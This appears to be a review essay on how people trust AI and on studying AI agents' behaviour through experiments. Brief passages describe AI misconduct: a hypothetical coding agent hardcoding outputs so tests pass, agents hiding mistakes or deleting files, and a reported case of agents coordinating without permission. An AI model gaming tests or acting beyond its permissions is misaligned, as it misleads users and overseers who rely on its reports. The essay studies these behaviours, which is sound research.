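Participants judged both the person and the robot to be more confident when they answered faster. They also gave higher confidence ratings on easy trials, but only when the answer was right. But although the robot and the person behaved alike, participants rated the robot as more confident, at 54.2 on average compared with 45.7 for the person.

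The gap remained when Colombatto and Fleming called the machine a "computer algorithm" instead of a robot. It shrank to about four points on a general knowledge quiz, and it vanished overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face. This suggested that participants used their beliefs about what machines are good at. To test that, the researchers showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and then made them equally accurate. Participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident, at 58.9 compared with 55.1.

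People seem to apply the same rules to people and machines but start from different expectations. Their expectations also vary from person to person, so a pause over a sum means something different from an accountant than from a child. The difference in expectations weakens the idea that people forget they are dealing with a machine, but it fits the broader claim that they judge machines the way they judge people.

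These expectations also affected what participants did. In another experiment, participants chose an image, learned what an adviser had chosen, and could then change their choice. When the adviser disagreed, their odds of switching were about four times higher if they thought the adviser was an algorithm rather than a person, although both were equally accurate.

Speed can be a poor guide to an AI's confidence, since a language model may be slow only because its servers are busy. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* reports research suggesting that a quick reply can seem impulsive and a slower one thoughtful. People also interpret each other's pauses as either doubt or thought, so the social view fits either result, and it would be more convincing if it predicted which one to expect.

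### What people expect of an AI opponent

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) measured people's expectations of AI with a game economists call the beauty contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, and tied players share the prize.

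The average cannot be more than 100, so the target cannot be more than about 67. If all the players realise this, none will choose a number above that, so the target cannot be more than about 44. Repeating the argument eventually leads to zero, the game's equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own number. Most people choose much higher numbers because they doubt that the others will follow the reasoning that far. A player's choice therefore gives some idea of what they think of their opponents.

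In April 2024, 72 students played the game against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. They chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Three students (4.2%) chose zero against people, compared with 11 (15.3%) against the models. Six of these 11 said the models would be able to work out the answer. Four said they expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Although cooperation is a strange thing to expect in a contest for a fixed sum, this suggests that these four were thinking about the models' motives as well as their ability.

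The students were wrong about these models, both of which chose 50. The mistake did them no harm, because any lower number wins against two players who choose 50. Unless someone told them afterwards, they could have won without learning how poorly the models had reasoned. Today's models are far more capable, so the same belief might now be right.

The evidence that students expected more of the models is only suggestive. The students always played against people first, so they may have chosen lower numbers later simply because they had thought about the game for longer. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the human version of this game came first, the gap between the averages fell from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The students also gave their reasons after choosing, and only four mentioned cooperation.

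### Trust that serves the person who trusts

The trust described so far comes from trying to predict what a machine will do, even if people do it badly. People may also trust a system because doing so serves their interests. Everett and colleagues call this strategically motivated trust and consider it the least explored part of the subject. In studies they review, people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars protected passengers rather than pedestrians, and were less likely to call an AI's unfair decision unjust when they gained from it. Some people may also find an AI more persuasive when its advice is selfish. This differs from sycophancy, in which the system flatters the user, because the bias is in the person.

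Not all of these results show a bias. A passenger who trusts a car that puts passengers first may understand what it will do. People make similar choices about each other, and may prefer a less moral defence lawyer for strategic reasons. People who judge an unfair decision to be fair because they gained from it are more clearly biased.

This complicates the idea of moral trust, because an agent can be loyal to the person it works for and dishonest with everyone else. A man selling a car might trust his agent more after seeing it hide a fault from a buyer. The buyer would trust it less, and both could be right about how it would probably treat them. A survey of users alone would leave out the buyer's view.

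### Do social responses fade with experience?

The main rival explanation is that people treat machines socially out of habit, that the habit wears off as the machines become familiar, and that it has little effect on important choices. Heyselaar's failed replication supports the first part, and other research she cites points the same way. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage was gone after three weeks. People who talked to a chatbot over a similar period found it less likeable with each conversation.

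*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) replies that chatbots are still new and give much richer social cues than desktop computers did. The point about novelty gets weaker every year, now that more than a billion people use AI. Other researchers have revised the theory instead. As *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) explains, they propose that people with enough experience of machines develop separate "human-media" scripts, which they use with machines in place of the scripts they use with people. This is plausible, but the revised theory needs to specify when people will use each kind of script, or almost any behaviour will fit it.

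There is also evidence that people treat machines differently when a choice has consequences for someone. *One size fits all?* (2026) found that participants were less considerate towards robots than towards humans. It also cites a study in which people cooperated more with humans than with robots in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other. In the malaria charity experiment, people rated AI advisers far more trustworthy than human ones but donated about the same amount with either.

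On the other side, participants in the trust game sent less money to an AI agent they thought was selfish, and participants in the image task changed more of their answers in response to an algorithm. These were real choices, but the sums were very small and most participants met the machine only once. Even within Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, the gap between the robot and the person was largest at the start and narrowed as participants watched. Everett and colleagues note that much of the research measures people at a single point in time, and ask for studies that follow them for longer.

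Much of the disagreement may come from treating two kinds of social response as one. People are polite and generous to look after someone's interests, so they have less reason to be either once they decide that a machine has no interests. They judge character to predict what another party will do, which remains useful for as long as an agent can act against its user. If this is right, politeness and generosity should fade with experience much faster than the habit of judging character. Someone who has used an agent for a year may no longer thank it, but would still hesitate to give it her bank card if she had caught it hiding a mistake.

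## The view that trust belongs to makers and institutions

Someone who catches her AI agent hiding a mistake may feel that it has betrayed her. Many philosophers would say that only people can betray, and that her real complaint is against the company that built the agent. Some sociologists think that because she can check so little of the agent herself, she depends on the company, its incentives, its auditors and the law, and that research on trust should examine those.

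### Why some philosophers deny that people can trust machines

The philosophical argument starts from the difference between trusting something and relying on it. (Philosophers use "reliance" for an attitude of counting on something, while psychologists use it for an act.) A person who relies on a lift is disappointed when it breaks down, but she feels betrayed if a friend repeats her secret. Annette Baier and later Karen Jones explained the difference by motive. In their view, when we trust people, we expect them to act out of goodwill, moved by the thought that we are counting on them. Other philosophers, including Onora O'Neill, focus on commitment instead. They hold that the trusted person ought to do what is expected and deserves blame for failing.

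Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies both accounts to AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trusting someone involves confidence in them, a belief that they are competent, and vulnerability to what they do. People can have all of these towards an AI.
2. Trust also requires that the other party could betray us, so it must be able to act from goodwill or from a commitment.
3. Acting from goodwill requires feelings, and AI has none.
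4. Having a commitment requires being morally responsible for keeping it, and AI is not.
5. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it.

AI does satisfy a third account, on which trust is only a prediction from past performance. Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say they trust him.

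Ryan wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Today's agents handle a much wider range of tasks, but this alone doesn't defeat the argument, since an agent could be versatile and still feel nothing. Someone who thinks AI systems might have feelings could reject the third step but would still have to answer the fourth.

Like its software, a company has no feelings, so on the goodwill account it seems that people can't trust it either. Ryan notes that philosophers disagree about whether people can trust an organisation itself or only the people in it. The commitment account suits companies better, because they make promises and courts can hold them responsible. The case for trusting the maker instead of the machine therefore rests mainly on responsibility.

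### The dispute over the European guidelines

This argument became political in 2019, when the European Commission presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to Ryan, the guidelines apply trustworthiness to the technology itself, to the people and organisations behind it, and to the wider social and technical systems around it. He objects only to applying it to the technology itself. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found that AI guidelines in general tend not to distinguish between trust in people, institutions and technology.

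The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts, attacked the guidelines as soon as they appeared. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. By "ethics washing" he meant companies taking part in ethical debates to delay or prevent laws. As AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains the charge, the longer the debate lasts, the longer it takes for a law to disrupt a company's business.

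Metzinger told Times Higher Education that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" and that their concrete recommendations had no real substance, but he also called them the best of their kind in the world. AlgorithmWatch reports that pressure also came from two academics in the group, who threatened to withdraw if the text kept its concerns about long-term risks, which ended up in a footnote. It is hard to tell whether the guidelines delayed any law, because nobody knows when it would have come without them.

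Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility from developers to their systems. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its software, the manufacturer could say that the car made its own decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan answers that companies are responsible for the safety of what they sell, even when it acts in ways they did not design. He thinks it would be good if this made them more cautious about releasing products.

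If an agent deletes a client's files, it may be true both that the agent made a mistake and that the company sold an agent that could delete files without asking. Only the second statement identifies someone who can pay for the damage. But calling an agent untrustworthy need not excuse its maker, just as calling a bridge unsafe usually draws attention to its engineers. Ryan's case that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility is mainly conceptual, and researchers could test whether such talk makes people blame companies less.

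### Trust in a system of rules

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) make the sociological argument. The usual models of trust, including the one by Mayer and colleagues, describe someone who assesses another party, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards argue that the public can do little of this with AI. Most people lack the expertise to assess an AI system and often don't know when they are dealing with one. Companies and governments also use AI on them whether or not they agree.

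The last point applies more when an employer's agent reads a job applicant's form than when someone chooses her own agent. But even the woman who uses an agent to book flights cannot easily find out whether its maker takes commissions from airlines, or whether anyone will compensate her for a wrong ticket.

Knowles and Richards point out that people in modern societies already rely on far more experts and organisations than they could assess. People do this by trusting that a system has rules and that someone enforces them. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the two say this trust grows where the public meets a system's representatives, such as a doctor in a white coat. The representatives must visibly follow the rules, and the system must punish those who don't. It must also give some people the power to enforce its rules, and keep that power in check.

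Knowles and Richards use "institution" to mean this whole system of rules and enforcement, not the AI companies. A person might therefore distrust every AI company and still have good reason to use an agent, much as someone might fly with an airline she distrusts because regulators can ground unsafe planes. Knowles and Richards think the public has good reason not to trust AI until such a system exists, and they want companies to document their AI in a form outsiders can audit.

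This argument is in some tension with the philosophical one. A company that behaves well only because it fears fines is like the sexist employer, so on Baier's account regulation makes it reliable but not trustworthy. Reliability may be enough for many purposes, since a traveller who gets the right ticket has little reason to care about the company's motives. She has more reason to care where no rule applies or nobody enforces the rules.

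Public opinion on other technologies gives the sociological view some support. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that trust in a technology depends partly on confidence in the institutions that develop, sell and regulate it. The share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell to 37% by 2014 and to 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe. If the scientists are right, this also shows that distrust of institutions can lead people to reject something safe.

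Trust in institutions may not always carry over to AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) notes that researchers often assume it does, but that some people might welcome AI as a replacement for an institution they distrust. The World Values Survey data it analyses cannot settle this, because the survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace a particular institution.

### Do people trust AI companies less than AI?

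Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trust AI's makers even less than AI. For trust in the makers, it cited a CNBC/Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. According to Wilkins' *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (2026), the survey asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" about nine executives, and most respondents chose "don't trust" for each. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reported that distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp.

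For attitudes to AI itself, Euronews used a different survey, in which Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans aged 18 to 34 were more concerned. Concern is not the same as distrust, since someone could find an agent completely reliable and still worry that it will take her job. So the two surveys don't show that people trust the makers less.

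The figures for individual executives may also overstate distrust. Nadella's 35% "trust" and 65% "don't trust" add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say that they didn't know. About 76% said they did not trust Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes tracking surveys in which 73% of US adults had no opinion about Anthropic. The two groups differ in age, but some of the 76% may not have known who Amodei was.

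Laughlin also reports a better comparison, a Morning Consult poll that asked the same 1,048 US adults about both AI and its makers on 6 May 2026. When asked "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?", 37% said a lot or some, 27% a little, and 36% not at all. The poll also asked which groups people could trust to use AI responsibly. For AI companies, the share who said yes was 14 percentage points lower than the share who said no.

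Whether people trust AI less than the companies that make it depends on how one counts "a little". Counting it as distrust gives AI a net score of 37 − 63 = −26, worse than the companies' score, while counting it as trust gives 64 − 36 = +28, much better. The survey shows that many Americans distrust both, but not that they distrust the companies more.

The same survey casts doubt on the hope that government will provide the missing trust. The federal government's net score was −28, compared with −14 for AI companies, though the question was about using AI, not regulating it. In the CNBC survey, 40% of young Americans wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation. People may want the government to make rules even if they have little confidence in it.

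### Can research leave the machine out?

Everett and colleagues reply that the philosophers may be right about the concept of trust, but that whether people in fact respond to AI systems as parties they can trust is a separate, psychological question. They cite evidence that people find it natural to speak of trusting an AI. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh makes a similar proposal and calls this response "quasi-trust". Ryan answers that it is misplaced trust. He may be right, but misplaced trust still needs studying, just as it would be useful to know why people trust fraudsters.

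People's behaviour also partly follows their attitude to the machine. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an automated adviser should invest. Participants' trust in the adviser accounted for 24% of the variation in the amounts. The money was imaginary, but a theory that covered only trust in the bank would leave out this link.

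Agents make it even harder to leave the machine out of an account of trust, because they choose their own steps. The maker of the flight agent does not decide which ticket it buys, and the agent may misread dates even if its maker is honest and well regulated. Ryan can reply that the maker is still responsible, and that seems right. But users also need to know which tasks to leave to the agent, just as neighbours need to know what a dog is like even though its owner is responsible for its bites.

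Buechner and Tavani take a middle position, proposing that people can trust a whole network of humans, organisations and artificial agents. Ryan rejects this too, arguing that eBay's users trust the company and its staff but only rely on its algorithms. For empirical researchers, whether to call an attitude "trust" or "reliance" matters less than measuring attitudes to the company and to the agent separately, so that they don't mistake answers about the company for answers about the agent.

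### Testing audits, seals and liability

If trust belongs to institutions, researchers should study whether audits, certification and liability give people good reason to depend on an agent. The value of certification depends largely on the auditor. Suppose 50 of 100 agents are safe. A strict auditor certifies 45 of the safe agents and 5 of the unsafe ones, so 90% of the agents it certifies are safe. A lenient auditor, afraid of losing clients, certifies the same 45 safe agents and 40 unsafe ones, so only 53% of the agents it certifies are safe, barely better than choosing at random.

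People seem to consider who issued a seal. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), labels had more effect when the stakes were high, and they eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance.

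Tausch and colleagues tested stronger forms of assurance. They told some of their 520 participants that TÜV, a German body known for inspecting cars, had certified the automated adviser. Others read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly, and a third group read nothing about its quality. A fourth group had a human adviser. The table shows the averages for the automated advisers.

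| | Trust (1 to 5) | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. One reason may be that participants read that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Learning how the investment had turned out affected their trust much more, even though they read that the market was partly responsible. They may have weighed luck too heavily relative to the proof.

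These experiments measure whether assurance raises trust, but a seal could raise trust in good and bad agents alike. To test whether assurance improves warranted trust, researchers would need to give people agents of known quality, with seals from strict and lenient auditors, and see whether people relied more on the good agents and less on the bad ones.

Researchers need a different kind of study for liability, because it should affect companies before it affects users. If makers had to pay for wrong bookings, they would have a reason to build agents that made fewer of them. Users' trust would then be better justified even if it did not rise, so a survey of users could miss the improvement. Researchers would have to compare agents' error rates under different liability rules.

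## The view that agents should be studied as behaving subjects

Many behavioural scientists think tests of AI agents should look at more than errors. An agent that books flights could buy a valid ticket to the right city every time and still always choose the first flight listed. Its error rate would be zero, but its user would often pay too much, and airlines would have a reason to compete for the top of the list. To discover this habit, a researcher would have to watch how the agent chooses, much as psychologists watch people and biologists watch animals.

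### Why researchers watch behaviour

Social scientists have worked with artificial agents for about as long as computers have existed. The first social science PhD thesis based on computer simulation appeared about five years after the first programmable computer began operating (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025, *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*). Those early agents were models of people. In 1969 Herbert Simon asked whether there could be a science of artificial things for their own sake, and in 2019 Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed one for intelligent machines in *Machine behaviour*.

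Rahwan and colleagues' main argument for studying behaviour is that nobody can see enough of a system's inner workings. Companies keep their code and training data secret, so outsiders often see only a system's inputs and outputs. Even engineers with the code may be unable to say why the system produced a given output. Behaviour also depends on the system's surroundings, including other machines, and reading the code won't show what those will do. Rahwan and colleagues add that the people who study machines are mostly the people who build them. They are good at measuring whether a machine does its job, but few are trained in behavioural experiments.

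Proponents of this view organise the field around four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals. A researcher could ask what triggers the flight agent's habit (perhaps the agent stops reading at the first acceptable flight) and how the agent acquired it (perhaps from records of hurried human shoppers). The other two questions concern why the habit survives. Quick bookings may please customers, leaving the company little reason to change the agent, and developers may have reused part of an older shopping program. The answers can all be true at once, and each suggests a different remedy.

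Rahwan and colleagues say that studying a machine's behaviour doesn't imply that the machine is morally responsible for it, so their view is compatible with holding its makers accountable. They also warn against treating machines too much like people or animals, because machine intelligence may be quite alien.

### Testing a safety method on people

In the same year, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made a different case for social science in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Developers hoped to teach AI systems human values by asking people which of two answers or actions is better and training the systems on the replies. If people judge badly, the AI will learn their mistakes. How well people judge is a question about human psychology, so Irving and Askell wanted psychologists and other social scientists to help answer it with experiments.

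Irving and Askell concentrated on a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn only to win. The hope is that honest debaters will win because they can point out lies that the judge would have missed. But a judge who is easily fooled would reward whichever system lies best. Irving and Askell therefore expected debate to amplify the judge's quality, so that it works if the judge's ability is above some threshold and fails if it is below.

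Majority voting, which they suggest as one way for judges to work together, has a similar threshold. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than any one of them, at about 35%.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters too. In their first prototype, two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge. They could draw rectangles on the image to support their claims, but the judge saw only the rectangles. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater won most of the informal games by forcing the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller areas, until one pixel was enough to expose the lie.

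That result might not carry over to AI. A judge could catch a human liar by asking both sides to list as many details as they could in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. A machine may not find this hard.

Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In the first, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert never learned of the misunderstanding, so couldn't correct it. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. A few informal trials cannot show whether debate works, but the first debate revealed a problem unrelated to machine learning.

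ESSEC Metalab points out that researchers can now run the experiment with language models as the debaters, instead of human stand-ins, and a human as the judge. This also spares them the cost of finding experts. Researchers can then also study how the models argue.

### Same result, different behaviour

Later papers turned these proposals into a research programme. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that a model does not determine an agent's behaviour by itself, just as a brain does not determine a person's. The behaviour also depends on the memory, planning and tools that developers add, and on what the agent encounters. In one simulated village they describe, agents organised a Valentine's Day party that nobody had programmed and that would have been hard to predict from studying the underlying model alone.

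*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 workshop, argues that behavioural experiments are more necessary for some agents than for others. A robot vacuum cleaner has few possible actions and an algorithm that people can inspect, so there is little need for experiments to predict what it will do. Experiments are more useful for language-model agents, which can do almost anything with a computer and whose makers disclose little about their training. The paper compares these agents to people, because scientists have learned to predict human behaviour without knowing much about how the brain produces it.

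Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make the fullest case, in *Position*, for watching how an agent works and not only whether it succeeds. They start from the fact that very different behaviour can lead to the same result. Two negotiators may win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats.

One of their examples concerns coding agents. Suppose a program should add 20% tax to a price but doesn't, and two tests check it at £100 and £250. One agent repairs the formula. The other adds two lines that return £120 and £300 for only those prices. Both programs now pass the tests, but the second is still wrong for £80.

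In their notation, M is the score on the test and φ is the property someone cares about, such as robustness. If two agents have the same M but a different φ, then M does not identify φ, and more runs of the same test will not reveal the difference. A behavioural test adds a second measure, taken from the record of the agent's actions, that differs whenever φ does. For the coding agents, this measure could be the kind of edit each one made.

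Some AI researchers would rather study a model's internal workings to explain its outputs, an approach called interpretability. This has a clear advantage, since behavioural testers can only try so many situations and an agent may behave differently in the next. Cherep, Singh and Maes reply that it is hard to use findings about a model's internals to predict what an agent will do across many settings. They think the approaches complement each other, because researchers can use behavioural tests to find a pattern and interpretability to explain it. This seems right. It also means that the argument from opacity is weaker for models whose makers publish their internal values, or weights, since outsiders can study those models both ways.

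### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest behavioural test is to change one thing about a situation and see whether the agent's choice changes. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, did this in an online shop. The agent had two similar products open in separate browser tabs and had to put one in the cart. Software between the agent and the shop edited the pages before the agent saw them, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" under one product's name.

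The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten such lines, or nudges. They tested each pair with each nudge on the first product, on the second and on neither, for a total of 1,500 combinations. They ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models, and 30 people each made 50 of the same choices. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. An effect of +30 means, for instance, that an agent picked a product 80% of the time with the feature and 50% without it.

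| | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |

GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, behaved much like the imaginary flight agent and chose the first product almost regardless of anything else. Most of the others chose mainly by ratings. When the researchers paired products with equal ratings, the agents often chose by price instead, and Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product reached 93 points. When prices were equal as well, the effect of price largely disappeared, as expected if the agents had been responding to price itself and not to something associated with it. The nudges then had more influence, and their effect on GPT-5 rose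 from 13 points to 53.

Cherep and colleagues call the agents "strongly biased choosers". This is a fair description of how they responded to tab order, which gives no information about the products. It is less fair for ratings and prices, because the agents had no instructions about what the user wanted, and picking the better-rated of two similar products is a sensible default. Some nudges also contained useful information. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real saving, and a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, if true, is a reason to buy.

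Averaging also complicates the comparison with people, because opposite preferences can cancel out. If half the participants always chose the cheaper product and half distrusted low prices and always chose the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though price decided every choice. Repeated runs of one model are more like repeated tests of one person, so its preferences don't cancel out in this way. The small average effects in people may therefore hide individuals who respond as strongly as the agents do. Testing whether an agent is easier to sway than its own user would require comparing it with individuals.

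The researchers also told six of the models about the user. An expert's recommendation had almost no effect if the user didn't trust experts, and price decided almost everything if the user was on a tight budget. Stating a preference therefore works, but the models apply it almost absolutely. An agent told only that the user has a tight budget might not pay 50p more for a kettle with much better reviews, even though a person on that budget might.

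### Working out a strategy from actions

The steps that lead to a choice reveal more than the choice itself. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) recorded those steps for eight language models playing a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets. Each basket holds between 0 and 10 of each kind of prize, and each kind is worth a stated number of points. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B is worth 11, a basket with six As and four Bs is worth 6 × 19 + 4 × 11 = 158 points. The contents are hidden at first, and the player loses 2 points each time they reveal how many of one prize a basket holds.

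Looking therefore reduces a player's risk but uses up points, and looking at everything uses up the winnings. A player who picks at random earns 150 points on average, and one who uses the best possible strategy earns about 184. People earned about 161.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini scored about equally poorly, with 146.5 and 143.0 points and overlapping margins of error, but they played differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without revealing any cells. GPT-4o Mini revealed far too many, and tended to do so in multiples of five, which suggests that it was uncovering whole rows or columns of the table whether or not the information was worth the points. A developer would need to make GPT-3.5 Turbo reveal more cells and GPT-4o Mini reveal fewer, but could not tell this from the scores.

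The record also helps explain good scores. In rounds where the game offered a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total, four models earned exactly the same average, 179.5 points, as one would expect if all four always accepted the default. People given the same offer earned slightly less, though the difference was not statistically significant. The default was a good one, but if a seller had chosen it, the same readiness to accept would have benefited the seller.

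These models are now old, and today's may play much better. A more lasting problem with the method is that several strategies can produce the same actions. A model that opens the top row first may be looking for the most valuable prize or may just start at the top. To find out which, a researcher can move the most valuable prize to another row and see whether the model follows it. Reading such records by hand is also slow and subjective, so Cherep, Singh and Maes want automated tools to summarise and compare strategies.

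### Inferring an objective from choices

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. *AI Behavioral Science* recommends it for AI. A researcher gives the agent a series of choices and looks for the objective that best explains its decisions. The result is an "as-if" objective, meaning that the agent chooses as if it were pursuing that goal, with no claim about what happens inside it.

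Take an agent that divides money between itself (or its principal) and someone else. A simple hypothesis is that it maximises

value = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

where w is the weight on the other party. At w = 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at w = 0.5 it counts both parties equally.

Say the agent prefers 7 for itself and 6 for the other to 10 for itself and nothing for the other. Then:

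7(1 − w) + 6w > 10(1 − w)

7 − w > 10 − 10w

w > 1/3

So the agent puts at least some weight on the other party. Next it prefers 10 and nothing to 5 for itself and 7 for the other:

10(1 − w) > 5(1 − w) + 7w

10 − 10w > 5 + 2w

w < 5/12

Two choices have narrowed w to between 0.33 and 0.42. This estimate predicts that the agent will prefer 8 for itself and 5 for the other to 10 for itself and nothing for the other, because that preference requires only that w be above 2/7, or about 0.29. If the agent takes the 10 instead, no single value of w can explain all three choices, and the researcher has to give up the hypothesis or conclude that the agent is inconsistent.

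Two choices do not prove that the agent cares about the other's payoff as such. It might dislike inequality. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted language models' choices to a well-known formula of this kind, the Fehr–Schmidt model, which subtracts something from a player's own payoff for being behind the other player and something for being ahead. If the agent loses 0.5 for each point it is behind and 0.4 for each point it is ahead, it values the three options like this:

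| Own payoff, other's payoff | Value if w = 0.4 | Value if it dislikes inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 10, 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5, 7 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

Both hypotheses predict the same ranking of the options. To tell them apart, the researcher can offer the agent a choice of 5 for each party, or 5 for itself and 9 for the other. An agent that gives weight to the other's payoff will take the second option, since its own payoff is the same either way, and an agent that dislikes inequality will take the first.

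*LLM economicus?* also made each model pass a competence test before its choices counted. For example, a model had to work out correctly what it would earn if the other player accepted its offer. Without the test, researchers might mistake an arithmetic error for generosity.

The largest recent application concerns risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments without telling them how much risk to take. For example, one investment had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another had an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. All the models were risk averse, but to different degrees, so someone who asks an agent to invest her savings without mentioning risk may get a different portfolio depending on which company made the model.

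With models whose weights are public, Buchanan and Foster could directly measure how strongly a model prefers one option to another. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every possible next word or part of a word a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. At the usual setting, the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the difference between their scores, so a difference of 0.85 means that the model chooses A about 70% of the time. Economists can't read a person's preferences this way and have to estimate them from many choices, as do researchers studying a model whose maker hides the scores.

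The models nearly always ranked investments sensibly and preferred more return for the same risk. But the strength of a preference could change when the researchers moved an option within the list or added a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others. If such a change cut the difference in scores from 0.85 to 0.4, the model would still prefer A but choose it only 60% of the time. When two options have close scores, the same change could reverse the choice.

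The models had to answer immediately with a single letter, which limits the findings. Buchanan and Foster compare this to fast, intuitive thinking in people. An agent that first reasons about its user's age and savings might choose differently. The two also found that further training could give a model almost exactly the attitude to risk they wanted, so a developer who dislikes a model's test results can retrain it.

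An as-if objective can be relied on only in situations like those it was estimated from. *AI Behavioral Science* acknowledges that an estimate may not hold under a differently worded prompt, and that a company can change its model between tests. Researchers also dispute whether games designed for people measure the same thing in an AI. According to the paper, researchers should at least record which model they tested, the date and the prompt, and report the full distribution of its answers instead of only the most common one.

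### Groups of agents

Some behaviour appears only when agents interact. Cherep, Singh and Maes suggest that an agent that is cautious on its own might take more risks when it has competitors. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of agents that had coordinated with one another without permission. Tests of one agent at a time cannot detect such coordination.

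*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) used the naming game, which researchers had already run with people, to study how language-model agents come to share a convention. Agents meet in pairs, and each tries to use the same name as its partner. Each agent uses its memory of past rounds to guess what its next partner will say. No agent sees the whole group, and nobody announces a rule. When a pair matches, both agents are more likely to use that name again, so a name that gets slightly ahead tends to spread until everyone uses it.

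The more surprising result was collective bias, in which groups settled on some names more often than others even when individual agents showed no initial preference. With two names and no bias, about 50 groups in 100 should settle on each. If 80 settle on the same one, something in the way agents respond to each other must favour it. Perhaps an agent that has met each name once leans slightly towards one of them. Testing an agent alone, with no history, would not reveal this.

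The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did, and found that small minorities of these agents could overturn an established convention. Controlled experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25% of the group. Estimates from studies outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership. If the tipping point for agents is near 0.3% in any setting that matters, someone who controls less than 1% of them could change how all the rest behave.

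Critics objected that the models may have read about such experiments in their training data, and that it is trivial for an agent to stick to a name that has just worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the rule for remembering names is a standard part of the game and doesn't explain the collective bias or the tipping points. This answers the objection about triviality better than the one about training data. The reply notes that the tipping points matched predictions from experiments with people, but a model that had read about those experiments might produce the same match. The collective bias is stronger evidence, because it is harder to see how reading about the game would make groups favour one arbitrary name.

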